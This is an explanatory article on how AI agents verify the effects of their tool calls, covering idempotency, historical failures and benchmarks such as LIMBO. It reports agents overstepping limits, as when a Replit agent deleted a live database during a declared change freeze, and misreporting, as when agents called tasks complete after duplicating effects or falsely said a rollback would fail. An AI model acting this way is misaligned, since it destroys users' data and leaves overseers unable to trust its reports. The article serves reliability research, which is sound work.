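# How AI agents can verify what their actions did before acting again

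## Why can an agent not trust the reply to its own action?

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly asks outside software to do something and reads the reply, until it has finished its task. Each request is a *tool call*. Agents use tool calls to send email, charge cards, move files and start deployments (releases of new software onto live machines). When an agent chooses its next step, it often has only the last reply to go by, and that reply may not make clear what happened. Engineers have faced this problem in computer networks since the 1970s, and roboticists have faced it for about as long. Agents that run on language models face it too, with an added complication of their own.

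An agent might need to collect 120 dollars from a customer. It makes one tool call to a billing service, which should charge the customer's card and mark the invoice as paid. The call times out, which means only that the software stopped waiting for an answer. The agent can send the charge again or report a failure.

Which of these is right depends on what the call did, which the error message does not show. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents whose tools fail in this way, distinguishes five possible states of the world after such a call. The table applies them to the 120 dollars, assuming that a second request would go through normally and that the service cannot recognise it as a repeat.

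| What became of the first request | If the agent sends the charge again | If the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | The customer pays 120 dollars, as intended | The customer pays nothing |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | The customer pays 240 dollars | The customer pays 120 dollars; the agent reports a failure |
| It is still in flight | The customer pays 240 dollars once both requests land | The customer pays 120 dollars some time after the agent has reported a failure |
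| It ran in part: the service took the money but left the invoice open | The customer pays 240 dollars and the invoice closes | The customer pays 120 dollars and later gets a reminder to pay |
| It ran twice | The customer pays 360 dollars | The customer pays 240 dollars; the agent reports a failure |

A blind retry charges the right amount in only one of the five states, while giving up does so in three. That is a poor reason to give up, because the states are not equally likely, and in many systems the most common may well be a request that never ran. A false report of failure also does harm, since a clerk who reads that the charge failed will probably send another.

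In Li's test environment, a double execution returns an ordinary success reply, so the agent sees no error that would make it suspect a problem. A double execution can also end in a timeout, if the network delivers the request twice and then loses the reply.

Reading the error message more carefully would not help the agent. Li calls two states *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a reply *o* when *P(o | s) = P(o | s′)* and every check of the service before the effect becomes visible also gives the same result. A timeout is equally probable, and byte-for-byte identical, whether the request never ran, ran but lost its reply, or is still in flight. The study compared agents' first moves after a timeout in matched pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the action had gone through. The moves did not depend on that difference, since they agreed in 87 percent of pairs, compared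 with 82 percent for two runs of the same world.

### The reply and the effect

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as a tuple *(a, r, S, S′)*, where *a* is the action, *r* is the reply, and *S* and *S′* are the states of the world before and after the call. The *effect* is the change from *S* to *S′*. A tool is *atomic* if *r* always matches that change, so that the action visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Much of the earlier work on teaching models to use tools assumed that tools were atomic. In practice, the effect and the reply go through separate channels, and either can fail while the other works.

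UT Austin's course handout *Transactions prevent; convergence repairs* describes one such failure from both sides. A program asks a code-hosting site to open a pull request (a proposed code change). The site creates pull request number 88 and sends back the standard code for "created", but the reply is lost and the program gets only a network timeout. Trying again would open a second pull request, while giving up would leave number 88 in existence with no record pointing to it.

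In a *lost acknowledgement*, the action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. In a *late commit*, a request that seemed to fail is still on its way and takes effect later. If the sender has retried in the meantime, the action can happen twice, as when a tenant hears nothing about a posted rent cheque, pays in cash, and the cheque then arrives. In *redelivery*, the network or a queue of waiting requests delivers one request twice, so the action can happen twice even though the sender made only one request and sees no error.

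The natural remedy is *effect verification*, which means establishing what an action changed by evidence other than its own reply. A read-only query for this purpose is a *read-back*. A read-back can miss a recent change because many services keep several copies of their data, and the change may take a while to appear in reads. This is called *eventual consistency*. In Li's formal version, a read at time *t* shows only what took effect before *t* − λ, where λ is the lag. The simulated services in that study have a lag of two minutes for a search of sent mail and three minutes for the posts on one social platform. An agent that searches for its email after ten seconds finds nothing, whether or not the email was sent.

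An action is safe to repeat if it is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out many times has the same effect as carrying it out once. The database engineer Pat Helland gives examples in his ACM Queue article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012). Sweeping a floor is idempotent. Withdrawing a billion dollars is not, but "process withdrawal XYZ if it has not already gone through" is. The withdrawal examples matter most for agents because they differ only in the form of the request. Repeating "charge 120 dollars" is dangerous, but repeating "make sure this invoice has its one charge of 120 dollars" is safe if the service keeps track of which requests it has already carried out. The service can do this if the request carries a label of its own, called an *idempotency key*.

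Any check also needs a *postcondition*, a statement that is true exactly when the intended effect is fully in place. For somebody leaving home, it might be "the front door stays shut when I push it"; having turned the key is only a reason to expect that. For the charge, the postcondition is that this invoice has exactly one charge of 120 dollars against it and its status is "paid". Mansoor and colleagues require an invoice record to exist and to have the right number and amount, because a check for existence alone would pass a half-written record. But their postcondition for activating a customer covers only the customer's status and activation date. It omits the welcome message, so an agent could send three and still pass, although the task allows exactly one.

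A postcondition describes only the final state, which may not show what happened along the way. If the agent charges the customer twice and then refunds one charge, a single charge remains. Li therefore uses a stricter measure, *exactly-once success*, which requires that every required effect happened and that none happened more often than required at any point. The agent still fails by that measure after the refund, because the customer paid twice.

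### When the reply reads "success"

A reply that reports success can also be misleading. Mansoor and colleagues note that when a single call contains several pieces of work, a service can return the ordinary web code for success after completing only some of them. If an agent sends three customers' charges in one call and gets that code after the service has processed only two, it will move on to the next task with one invoice unpaid.

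A success reply may also be accurate but confirm something other than the effect. Helland points out that when a machine acknowledges a message, it confirms only that the message has reached that machine. Knowing that a parcel has reached Memphis does not tell the sender that Grandmother will get her chocolates. The service that replies may have passed the work to another service, which may have passed it on again. Some systems even record a request as handled before they start on it, and if the work then fails, the result is the same as if the request had never arrived. An agent that reads "accepted" from a billing service may have learned only that the charge is in a queue.

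Some explicit errors are refusals, such as when the service is too busy, the caller has sent too many requests, or a field has the wrong name. In Li's environment, these errors mean that nothing ran. A general "internal server error" does not show this, because a service can carry out the action and then fail while composing its reply. An agent that treats this error as proof of failure makes the same mistake as one that retries blindly, although it appears to have better evidence.

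### Older versions of the problem

The best-known statement of this difficulty is a puzzle about two generals, which Gray (1978) presented to database designers in *Notes on data base operating systems*. Two armies are camped on either side of a valley held by the enemy. They win only if they attack together, but their messengers must cross the valley, where the enemy may capture them. The first general proposes an attack at dawn and will not risk attacking until he receives a confirmation. The second general sends one, but he then has to wait for word that it arrived.

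No number of messengers is enough. Suppose some scheme did work, and take the one that uses the fewest messages. Its last messenger might not get through, and the scheme has to work even then. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a scheme without it would also work, which contradicts the assumption that we had taken the one with the fewest messages.

The agent's problem is easier than the generals'. It does not have to act at the same moment as the billing service, and a reply from the service would be enough to tell it what happened, if the reply arrived. But as with the generals, adding more confirmations does not remove the uncertainty, because whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived.

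*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that only the receiving application can tell the sender whether it acted on a message. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a small packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message, but applications found little use for it because it confirmed only delivery. A network can also filter out duplicates that it has made itself, but if an application gets no answer and sends its request again, the network handles the second request as a new message. Only the application can recognise it as a repeat. The paper gives the example of a user who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login.

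The paper also describes a network at MIT that checked every message on each hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, between one check and the next. The checks on every hop passed, but over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

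By 2012, business software ran across many loosely connected services, and Helland described what the sender of a request knows at each stage. Before sending it, you are confident that the work has not been done. After the answer arrives, you know whether it has. In between, you have no idea, and the only guarantee is that each message arrives "zero or more times".

Roboticists approached the problem by looking at the effects of a robot's actions. The Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera, from 1966 through 1972, according to Nilsson's report *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey's software could not fully represent the world, and Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, concluded that such a robot must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. One program, STRIPS, made Shakey's plans, and another, PLANEX,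 carried them out. PLANEX had to answer several questions at every step, and Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, listed first whether the plan so far had produced the expected results.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the method. For every point in a plan, PLANEX works out the set of statements that must hold there for the remaining steps to succeed. Before each action, it tests these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set holds, the task is complete. Otherwise, PLANEX takes the action that follows the latest set that holds, or calls for a new plan if none holds. It therefore skips a step whose result is already there and repeats one that has failed.

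Fikes works through a scenario on paper in which the robot has to push three boxes together, but its stored map shows box 1 in the wrong place. On its way, the robot bumps into a box that isn't on the map, photographs it and tries again. It reaches its destination, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the map. The map now shows box 1 already beside box 2, so PLANEX skips the push.

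Shakey's tests check its map, which its sensors correct, and never the room itself. The trip to box 1 was wasted because the map was out of date, much as a read that returns old data misleads an agent. The error did little harm because "Go to box 1" and "push box 3 next to box 2" specify an end result, so Shakey could try again and lose little but time, whereas an agent that repeats a charge takes another 120 dollars from the customer.

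### What a language model adds

In all of these systems, someone wrote the retry rule in advance. An ordinary retry loop sends the same request a fixed number of times under fixed conditions, so an engineer can read it and work out the worst case. In a language-model agent, the model itself can decide to repeat a call, and the software beneath it may already have repeated that call without showing the model. This software includes the *harness*, the program around the model that runs its tool calls.

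Li tested a retry layer modelled on common defaults. After a timeout, a server error or a "too many requests" reply, it retries up to three times at growing intervals without reporting the retries to the model, so one tool call can send four requests. If the model calls the tool again after the timeout, the total can reach eight. If all eight are carried out and every reply is lost, the customer pays 960 dollars, but the model's transcript shows only two attempts.

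Unlike a loop that replays a stored request, the model may also phrase its second request differently. Twice in Li's runs, an agent changed the label that would have let the service recognise the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. But a model can also look through the customer's charges before it acts, wait, or ask somebody, which few retry loops do. Whether it does so depends on the model and its instructions. The user may never find out about a duplicate. In most of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed.

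## What has gone wrong when agents acted again without checking?

Several people whose agents destroyed their data have published accounts. In these accounts, the agent often takes a step that is safe only if the previous one worked, or tries to finish a half-done job another way. It seldom sends the same request twice. Two older automation failures, on the stock market and in cancer clinics, are closer to simple repetition, and investigators documented them far more thoroughly.

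### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that runs text commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, tried it in July 2025. He says in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* that he is not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder.

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the events described in Gupta's post-mortem. The agent said it could not rename a folder while inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. Its command to create the folder failed, but it went on to move the files as if the folder existed. When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to reverse the moves, but the agent could not find the files either.

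Gupta's explanation is based on how the Windows "move" command handles a destination that does not exist. If a folder called "archive" exists, moving a file to "archive" puts the file inside it. Otherwise, the command renames the file to "archive". Each later file moved there gets the same name and replaces the one before it, so only the last file survives. If Gupta is right, every move worked as Windows defines it, and a success reply to each one would have been accurate.

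Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, a programmer's term for a read-back. If the agent had listed the destination right after its first command, it would have found the folder missing while all the files were still in place.

The explanation may be wrong in its details. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that AI had helped him with the analysis, and readers challenged it in a Hacker News thread mirrored on the site frontpage. One objected that Windows stops with an error when a command tries to move several files onto a single name. Another noted that if the files had overwritten each other, one file with the folder's name should have remained, but the agent's command output showed no such file. The commenters disagreed about where the files had gone but did not dispute that the agent had lost them.

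In one reader's reconstruction, the agent first moved everything with a single command, which on Windows moves the files but leaves the subfolders behind. It then found subfolders in a place it expected to be empty and moved them one by one to the same destination. The leftover subfolders were a sign that the previous step had not gone as planned, and the agent could have stopped there to check the destination. It would have been too late for the files, but checking might have saved the subfolders.

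The agent may have been unable to inspect the destination, which was outside the project folder. It told Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside that folder. If so, the sensible check before sending files there was to ask Gupta whether the new folder had appeared.

Agents can destroy files by giving them all one name, whether or not that happened on Gupta's computer. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that was asked to rename about 883 images. The agent wrote a loop that relied on a feature of one command-line program, bash, but ran it in another, zsh, which lacks the feature in that form. The part of each new name that should have come from the old name was left blank, so every image got the same name and replaced the one before it. Only one file, of about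 50 kilobytes, remained.

The agent ran the whole loop at once, so it could not check the result of one rename before starting the next. Trying it on one image first would have exposed the missing number in the new name without losing any files. A reply on Cursor's behalf recommends first printing the full list of planned renames and checking that no two new names are the same. The user also complains that the agent did not count the files before and after. A count afterwards would have revealed the loss, but the user found no local backup from which to restore the files.

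A commenter on Gupta's post reported a more literal case of repeated work. Anthropic's model Claude was working from a to-do list and started writing an application's database queries, although that item was already ticked off. It deleted every file in the folder that held the existing queries and began writing new ones. When the commenter asked why, Claude answered that it had seen the files and deleted them because it thought the task was still to be done. It had in effect performed a read-back but had not recognized the files as evidence that the work was finished.

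### A clean-up that deleted the original

The fullest account by an owner is Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). It describes how an agent deleted the platform where DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses, kept two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

The case involves Terraform, a program that sets up rented servers and databases to match a written description and records what it has created in a *state file*. If something is in the description but not in the state file, Terraform creates it. Its "destroy" command deletes everything listed in the state file. Terraform therefore has an accurate record of what exists only if it is using the right state file.

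On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. He had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started to build it again. Grigorev noticed an implausibly long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of the duplicates.

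The first plan for removing them was sound. The agent would list what was running on Amazon, which hosted the platform, identify the new resources, and delete only those. While it did so, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder from his other computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

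The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with Amazon's tools and would run "destroy" instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. But the state file now in place described the real platform. The plan would have been reasonable with the file from earlier in the evening, which covered only the duplicates. Grigorev found the agent's argument logical and let the command run. It removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

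Terraform can list what a command will change before carrying it out. That list would have included the courses database, so Grigorev or the agent could have seen that the command was aimed at the wrong target. But Grigorev's timeline describes a command with automatic approval, which skips the usual request for confirmation. Checking the result afterward would have been too late to protect the database. When Grigorev opened the course website, it was already down.

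An empty search result may prove little. When Grigorev looked for a backup, Amazon's console listed no snapshots of the database, although its event log recorded that one had been made at two that morning. He could not tell whether the snapshot was gone or just not displayed. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that his console did not show, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. If Grigorev had taken the empty list as final and rebuilt the platform without the data, the older courses' records would have been lost for good.

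Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault because he let an agent run commands he should have reviewed, relied on backups without testing that he could restore them, and left the database too easy to delete. He now runs every Terraform command himself. Each night, an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one of its tables. This tests whether the backup works, which a message reporting a completed backup does not.

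Grigorev's case involved two actions, so a check between them would have helped. But in April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS made a single deletion that nobody had authorised. The company could only have learned from effect verification what it had lost. Preventing such a loss depends on limiting the agent's permissions and requiring confirmation before the first attempt.

### An agent's account of its own deletion

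When an agent has done damage, its user will usually ask it what happened, and the answer can lead to another mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from the company Replit that builds applications from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune.

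The agent told Lemkin that it had run commands without permission and destroyed months of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that he would have found it was wrong. Given Masad's statement, the agent was more likely wrong about whether the data could be recovered than about the deletion. The two claims needed different checks. A query could show that the records were missing, but only trying to restore them, preferably into a separate copy, could show whether they were gone for good. An owner who believed the data was unrecoverable might have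 started re-entering it by hand, and perhaps overwritten something that a rollback could have saved.

The agent said that it had panicked when some queries came back empty. This explanation is harder to assess, because a model asked about its past behaviour produces a plausible answer from the transcript, and nothing in the reporting independently confirms this one. If the explanation is roughly right, the agent made the familiar mistake of acting on an empty result without checking its cause. A query can come back empty because the table has no rows, because the program is connected to the wrong database or because the query is faulty. Querying a table known to contain data would have helped the agent tell these causes apart before it changed anything.

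Replit responded with three measures that don't depend on the agent checking its work. It automatically separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Goods that had not arrived and a call that never ran

An agent's mistaken belief is easier to see in a simulation, because the researchers know the true state of the world. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for many simulated days. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the agent ordered goods and concluded that they had arrived before they had. It told a second agent, which handled the machine, to stock the undelivered items, and the instructions failed.

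If the agent had checked its stock, it would have seen that the delivery was still on its way and that it needed to wait. Instead, it took the errors for a breakdown of the whole system. It searched for a support team that did not exist, and after about 18 simulated days it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the daily fee of two dollars, which was good evidence that the business was still open. The charges puzzled the agent because it had assumed that announcing the closure was enough to close the business.

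This run is old for the field, and the benchmark's best Sonnet run managed the machine well, but this run is a useful example of how one error can lead to another. The agent's first false belief led to failures. The agent explained those failures with a second false belief, then acted on the second belief.

An agent can also repeat a failed action after being told why it failed. *Incident Report*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes Gemini CLI sending a request without the required file path, receiving an error that named the missing field, acknowledging the mistake and sending the same request again. The error was accurate and the action had never run. Checking the file would have given the agent no new information, so an agent stuck in this way needs a limit on its attempts.

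### Knight Capital's uncounted trades

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because its software kept placing orders that it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

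Knight's SMARS program took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. One of its older functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the count reached the size of the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

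In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers correctly handled orders that used the setting. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had the count that would have made it stop.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

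The exchanges reported the trades back to Knight, and another part of its system recorded that the customers' orders were complete. But this information never reached the component that determined whether to send another order. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Only 212 orders went in and millions came out, so even a crude comparison would have exposed the fault early.

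Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

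The engineers then made matters worse while trying to stop the orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they thought it was the cause. Those servers still had the old code, so new customer orders set off Power Peg there too. Comparing the software on all eight servers would have shown which one was different. Like Grigorev's agent, which was under less pressure, the engineers tried to repair a system without checking its actual state. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

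### Doses repeated on the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government agency files. In at least two of the accidents, an operator repeated a treatment because the display indicated that the patient had received little or no radiation.

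The first of these happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, during a patient's 24th treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", to give the dose that had apparently failed. The machine shut down again and still displayed "no dose". The operator retried four times in all, until the machine refused to continue. The patient complained of a burning sensation, and a technician from the manufacturer later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

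Pressing P to resume after a pause was standard procedure. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a full reset, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article. Pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. People with this experience associated "no dose" with pressing P again.

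In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested, and the operator pressed P. The clinic's documentation described the code only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, so the message could not be used to rule out an overdose.

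The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. The operator, outside the shielded room, could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died of the overdose five months later. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

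The operator had checked an instrument that measured the effect of her action, as an agent with a read-back does, but the instrument was wrong. Its reading was too low, probably because the chambers that measured the radiation had become saturated, meaning that the dose exceeded what they could register. The software gave no warning when this happened. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, had the same problem when he reproduced the fault. His own instrument first showed about 804 rads. He realised that it was saturated, adjusted it and found that the dose was above 4,000 rads. The manufacturer then measured 25,000.

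Hager was investigating because of a second accident in Tyler, three weeks after the first, with the same operator and the same error code. This time the intercom worked, so the operator heard the patient moaning, ran into the room and did not press P. Hearing him gave her a check that did not depend on the machine's sensors, and it prevented a second dose. But the first had already been delivered, and he died within three weeks.

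It is therefore unclear how much harm the repeats did. The doses varied widely when different clinics simulated the fault, and nobody can tell how much of the Hamilton patient's total dose came from each of the five attempts. After that accident, Canada's radiation authority asked the manufacturer to make a dose-rate malfunction end the treatment. The manufacturer instead cut the permitted repeats from five to three. That limit would not have helped in Tyler, where the operator pressed the key once.

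### What incident reports leave out

Leveson and Turner had access to court testimony and regulators' correspondence, but they still warn that the documents may contain errors and that they could learn little about how the manufacturer developed its software. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* lists one press report for Gupta's case, the WinBuzzer article, which relies on Gupta. The entry also links to what Gupta presents as the full record of the session, so an expert could test his explanation. For the renamed images and most of the stories in the Hacker News thread, the only evidence is the poster's own account.

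Incident databases can also merge separate problems. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines the deletion of files with a separate weakness that let attackers run commands and steal data. Its summary is labelled "AI generated". A researcher counting entries would treat two problems with different causes as one incident, and might conclude that Google's security patches had fixed both.

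These reports also probably overrepresent dramatic deletions relative to small repeated actions. They come from people who noticed the damage, could trace it to an agent and were willing to describe it in public, which in Grigorev's case meant admitting his own mistakes. An empty folder or a dead website is hard to miss, but a customer who receives the same email twice may just delete one copy, and a company that finds a duplicate payment can refund it quietly.

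Even compulsory reporting can miss most failures. In 1989 the head of the US government's audit office told Congress that the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals, as Leveson and Turner recount. At the time, manufacturers had to report these events but hospitals did not. The gaps affected the physicist in Tyler, who asked the manufacturer about earlier overdoses after the first accident there. Its staff told him they knew of none, although the company had already investigated the one in Hamilton.

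Successful recoveries are recorded even less often. One commenter in the frontpage thread described a session in which Claude deleted a program's main source file, noticed the mistake without prompting and restored it. Claude used the wrong command to restore the file, and it worked only because the commenter had told Claude to save a version after every step. No incident database would record that session, even though it is directly relevant to whether agents notice what they have done.

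These sources also don't count the sessions in which an agent created a folder, moved the files and caused no trouble. We therefore can't tell from the bug report about the 883 lost images whether such a fault occurs in one session in a hundred or one in ten million. To estimate how often agents repeat or build on actions they have misjudged, researchers have to run the same tasks many times and count every outcome.

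## How are agents tested, and how often do they repeat an action that had already worked?

To count repeated actions, researchers usually cause failures themselves, because waiting for real services to lose replies would take too long. They give an agent a task in a simulated workplace, make one of its actions go wrong and record what it does next.

Such a test can easily reward agents for retrying without checking whether the first attempt worked. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) exposes agents to timeouts, rate limits and incomplete replies, but the tool never runs during a simulated timeout, so sending the request again is always right. An agent that retried every timed-out order without checking would do well on this test but would place some orders twice in a real shop.

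### Building a fair test

The solution is to put the fault inside the simulated service, after the point where the action may take effect. The service can then charge the card, discard its reply and let the agent's call time out. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, works this way. It attaches each fault to one chosen action, such as the second customer's charge, so every model encounters the same failure at the same step. If the agent garbles that request, the service rejects it as usual, and the fault occurs only once the agent sends a valid one.

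Each failure should also come in two versions, one in which the action worked and one in which it did not. Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) used such pairs to test agents, and Li adopted the idea. An agent that always retries duplicates the action if it had worked, and an agent that always moves on leaves it undone if it had failed, so an agent has to find out what happened to do well in both versions. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) pairs each failure with a fault-free run of the same task, which separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task. Two small open models completed 84 percent of the fault-free runs but recovered from the failure in only 47 percent of the cases where they had completed the fault-free run.

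The grader also needs its own record of everything the agent caused. Without one, it would pass an agent that charges twice and then refunds the extra charge. Exactly-once success depends on two numbers from LIMBO's hidden ledger for each required effect *j*: *x<sub>j</sub>*, the number of times the effect occurred during the run, and *ℓ<sub>j</sub>*, the number of those occurrences that still stand at the end.

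Some graders miss duplicates that nobody has undone. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a finding that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, accepts a refund that the agent has issued twice. A repeated action can also leave the same final value as a single one, so *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), another study that injects faults, counts the operations that the target system recorded. After a lost or delayed response, each of its three simpler set-ups produced more than one operation in 33 of 50 trials. Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench also keeps a hidden ledger, but according to Li it reports results for scripted agents, so it measures what fixed retry rules do, not what a model would choose.

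Graders can also be wrong. Trofimov and Novikov graded runs by comparing copies of a database from before and after a failure, but discovered that their program had been skipping large tables and so registered no changes to shopping carts. They had also labelled seven runs harmless because the copies did not cover the tables the agent had written to. Li checked LIMBO with 31 tests, using scripted agents whose correct results were known in advance. For example, a script that always retries should produce duplicates only where the original action went through.

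### What LIMBO contains

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve task templates resemble routine office work. In one, the agent must refund a duplicate charge and leave the original alone. The longest is an urgent software fix that takes about ten actions across five services. Every set of instructions ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. The agent also has tools to wait, call a simulated on-call operator and file a closing report, in which it can list any action whose outcome it is unsure of.

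There are twelve fault modes, and several of them produce the same reply.

| What the agent sees | What has happened, by fault mode |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The action never ran; it ran and the reply got lost; it runs 90 seconds after the request; it runs between 40 seconds and two hours after the request |
| Internal server error | The action never ran; it ran anyway |
| Timeout on a batch of several items | The first half of the batch ran |
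| Success | The action ran twice |
| An error that explains itself | Nothing ran, because the service was briefly unavailable, was down for good, had received too many requests or had renamed a field |

Li tested nine models from five companies in September 2026, in 25,930 graded runs. The main experiment used 7,484 of those runs to test each model with each fault, in a bare loop of up to 40 tool calls. The other experiments varied the instructions, the harness and what the services offered. The grader uses the ledger and the final state of the services, without a model as judge.

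### How often agents repeated an action

The six strongest models repeated an action whose acknowledgement had been lost in only 0.5 percent of runs, because after a timeout they nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. When the service had carried out the action but returned an internal server error, the same models repeated it in 8 percent of runs. For two weaker models, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the combined rates were 18 percent after a lost acknowledgement and 47 percent after the server error.

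In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, got a server error, immediately sent the same email again, and reported the job as complete. Both emails had gone out. Models seem to have learned that a timeout leaves the outcome uncertain, but they still sometimes treat a server error as proof that the action failed.

The table gives percentages for five of the nine models. Its first column of figures combines the results for lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. In these cases, an agent can find out what its action did by reading back the state immediately.

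| Model | Duplicates where a read-back can settle it | Duplicates after a late commit | Duplicates after redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 | 71 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 51 |

GPT-4.1, the oldest of these models, completed only 87 percent of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the pooled figures. Its duplication rate of 83 percent shows how much this behaviour has changed between generations of models. The overall success rates in the last column don't reflect much of the difference in duplication. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are one point apart on overall success, but GPT-5.4 mini duplicated a fifth of the actions it could have checked, while Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated none.

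The six strongest models had duplicates in 56 percent of runs with a late commit and 74 percent of runs with redelivery. The agent did not repeat an action that had already worked in either case. In a late commit, the action has not yet happened when the agent looks for it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn, got a timeout, listed the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original post then appeared 90 seconds after the first request.

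The agent sees no sign of trouble when a request is redelivered, which is probably why GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 mini have nearly the same rate. This rate depends mostly on how many of LIMBO's actions a service would carry out twice if it received the request twice.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates was due to each factor. The choice of model accounted for 53 percent of it in failures that a read-back could resolve. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for 8 percent and the rules of the service for 81 percent. A better model therefore helps mainly with failures that it can investigate. It can still help somewhat with late commits, since the agent can decline to try again. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late commits, and in one recorded run it asked the operator about the missing LinkedIn post instead of posting again.

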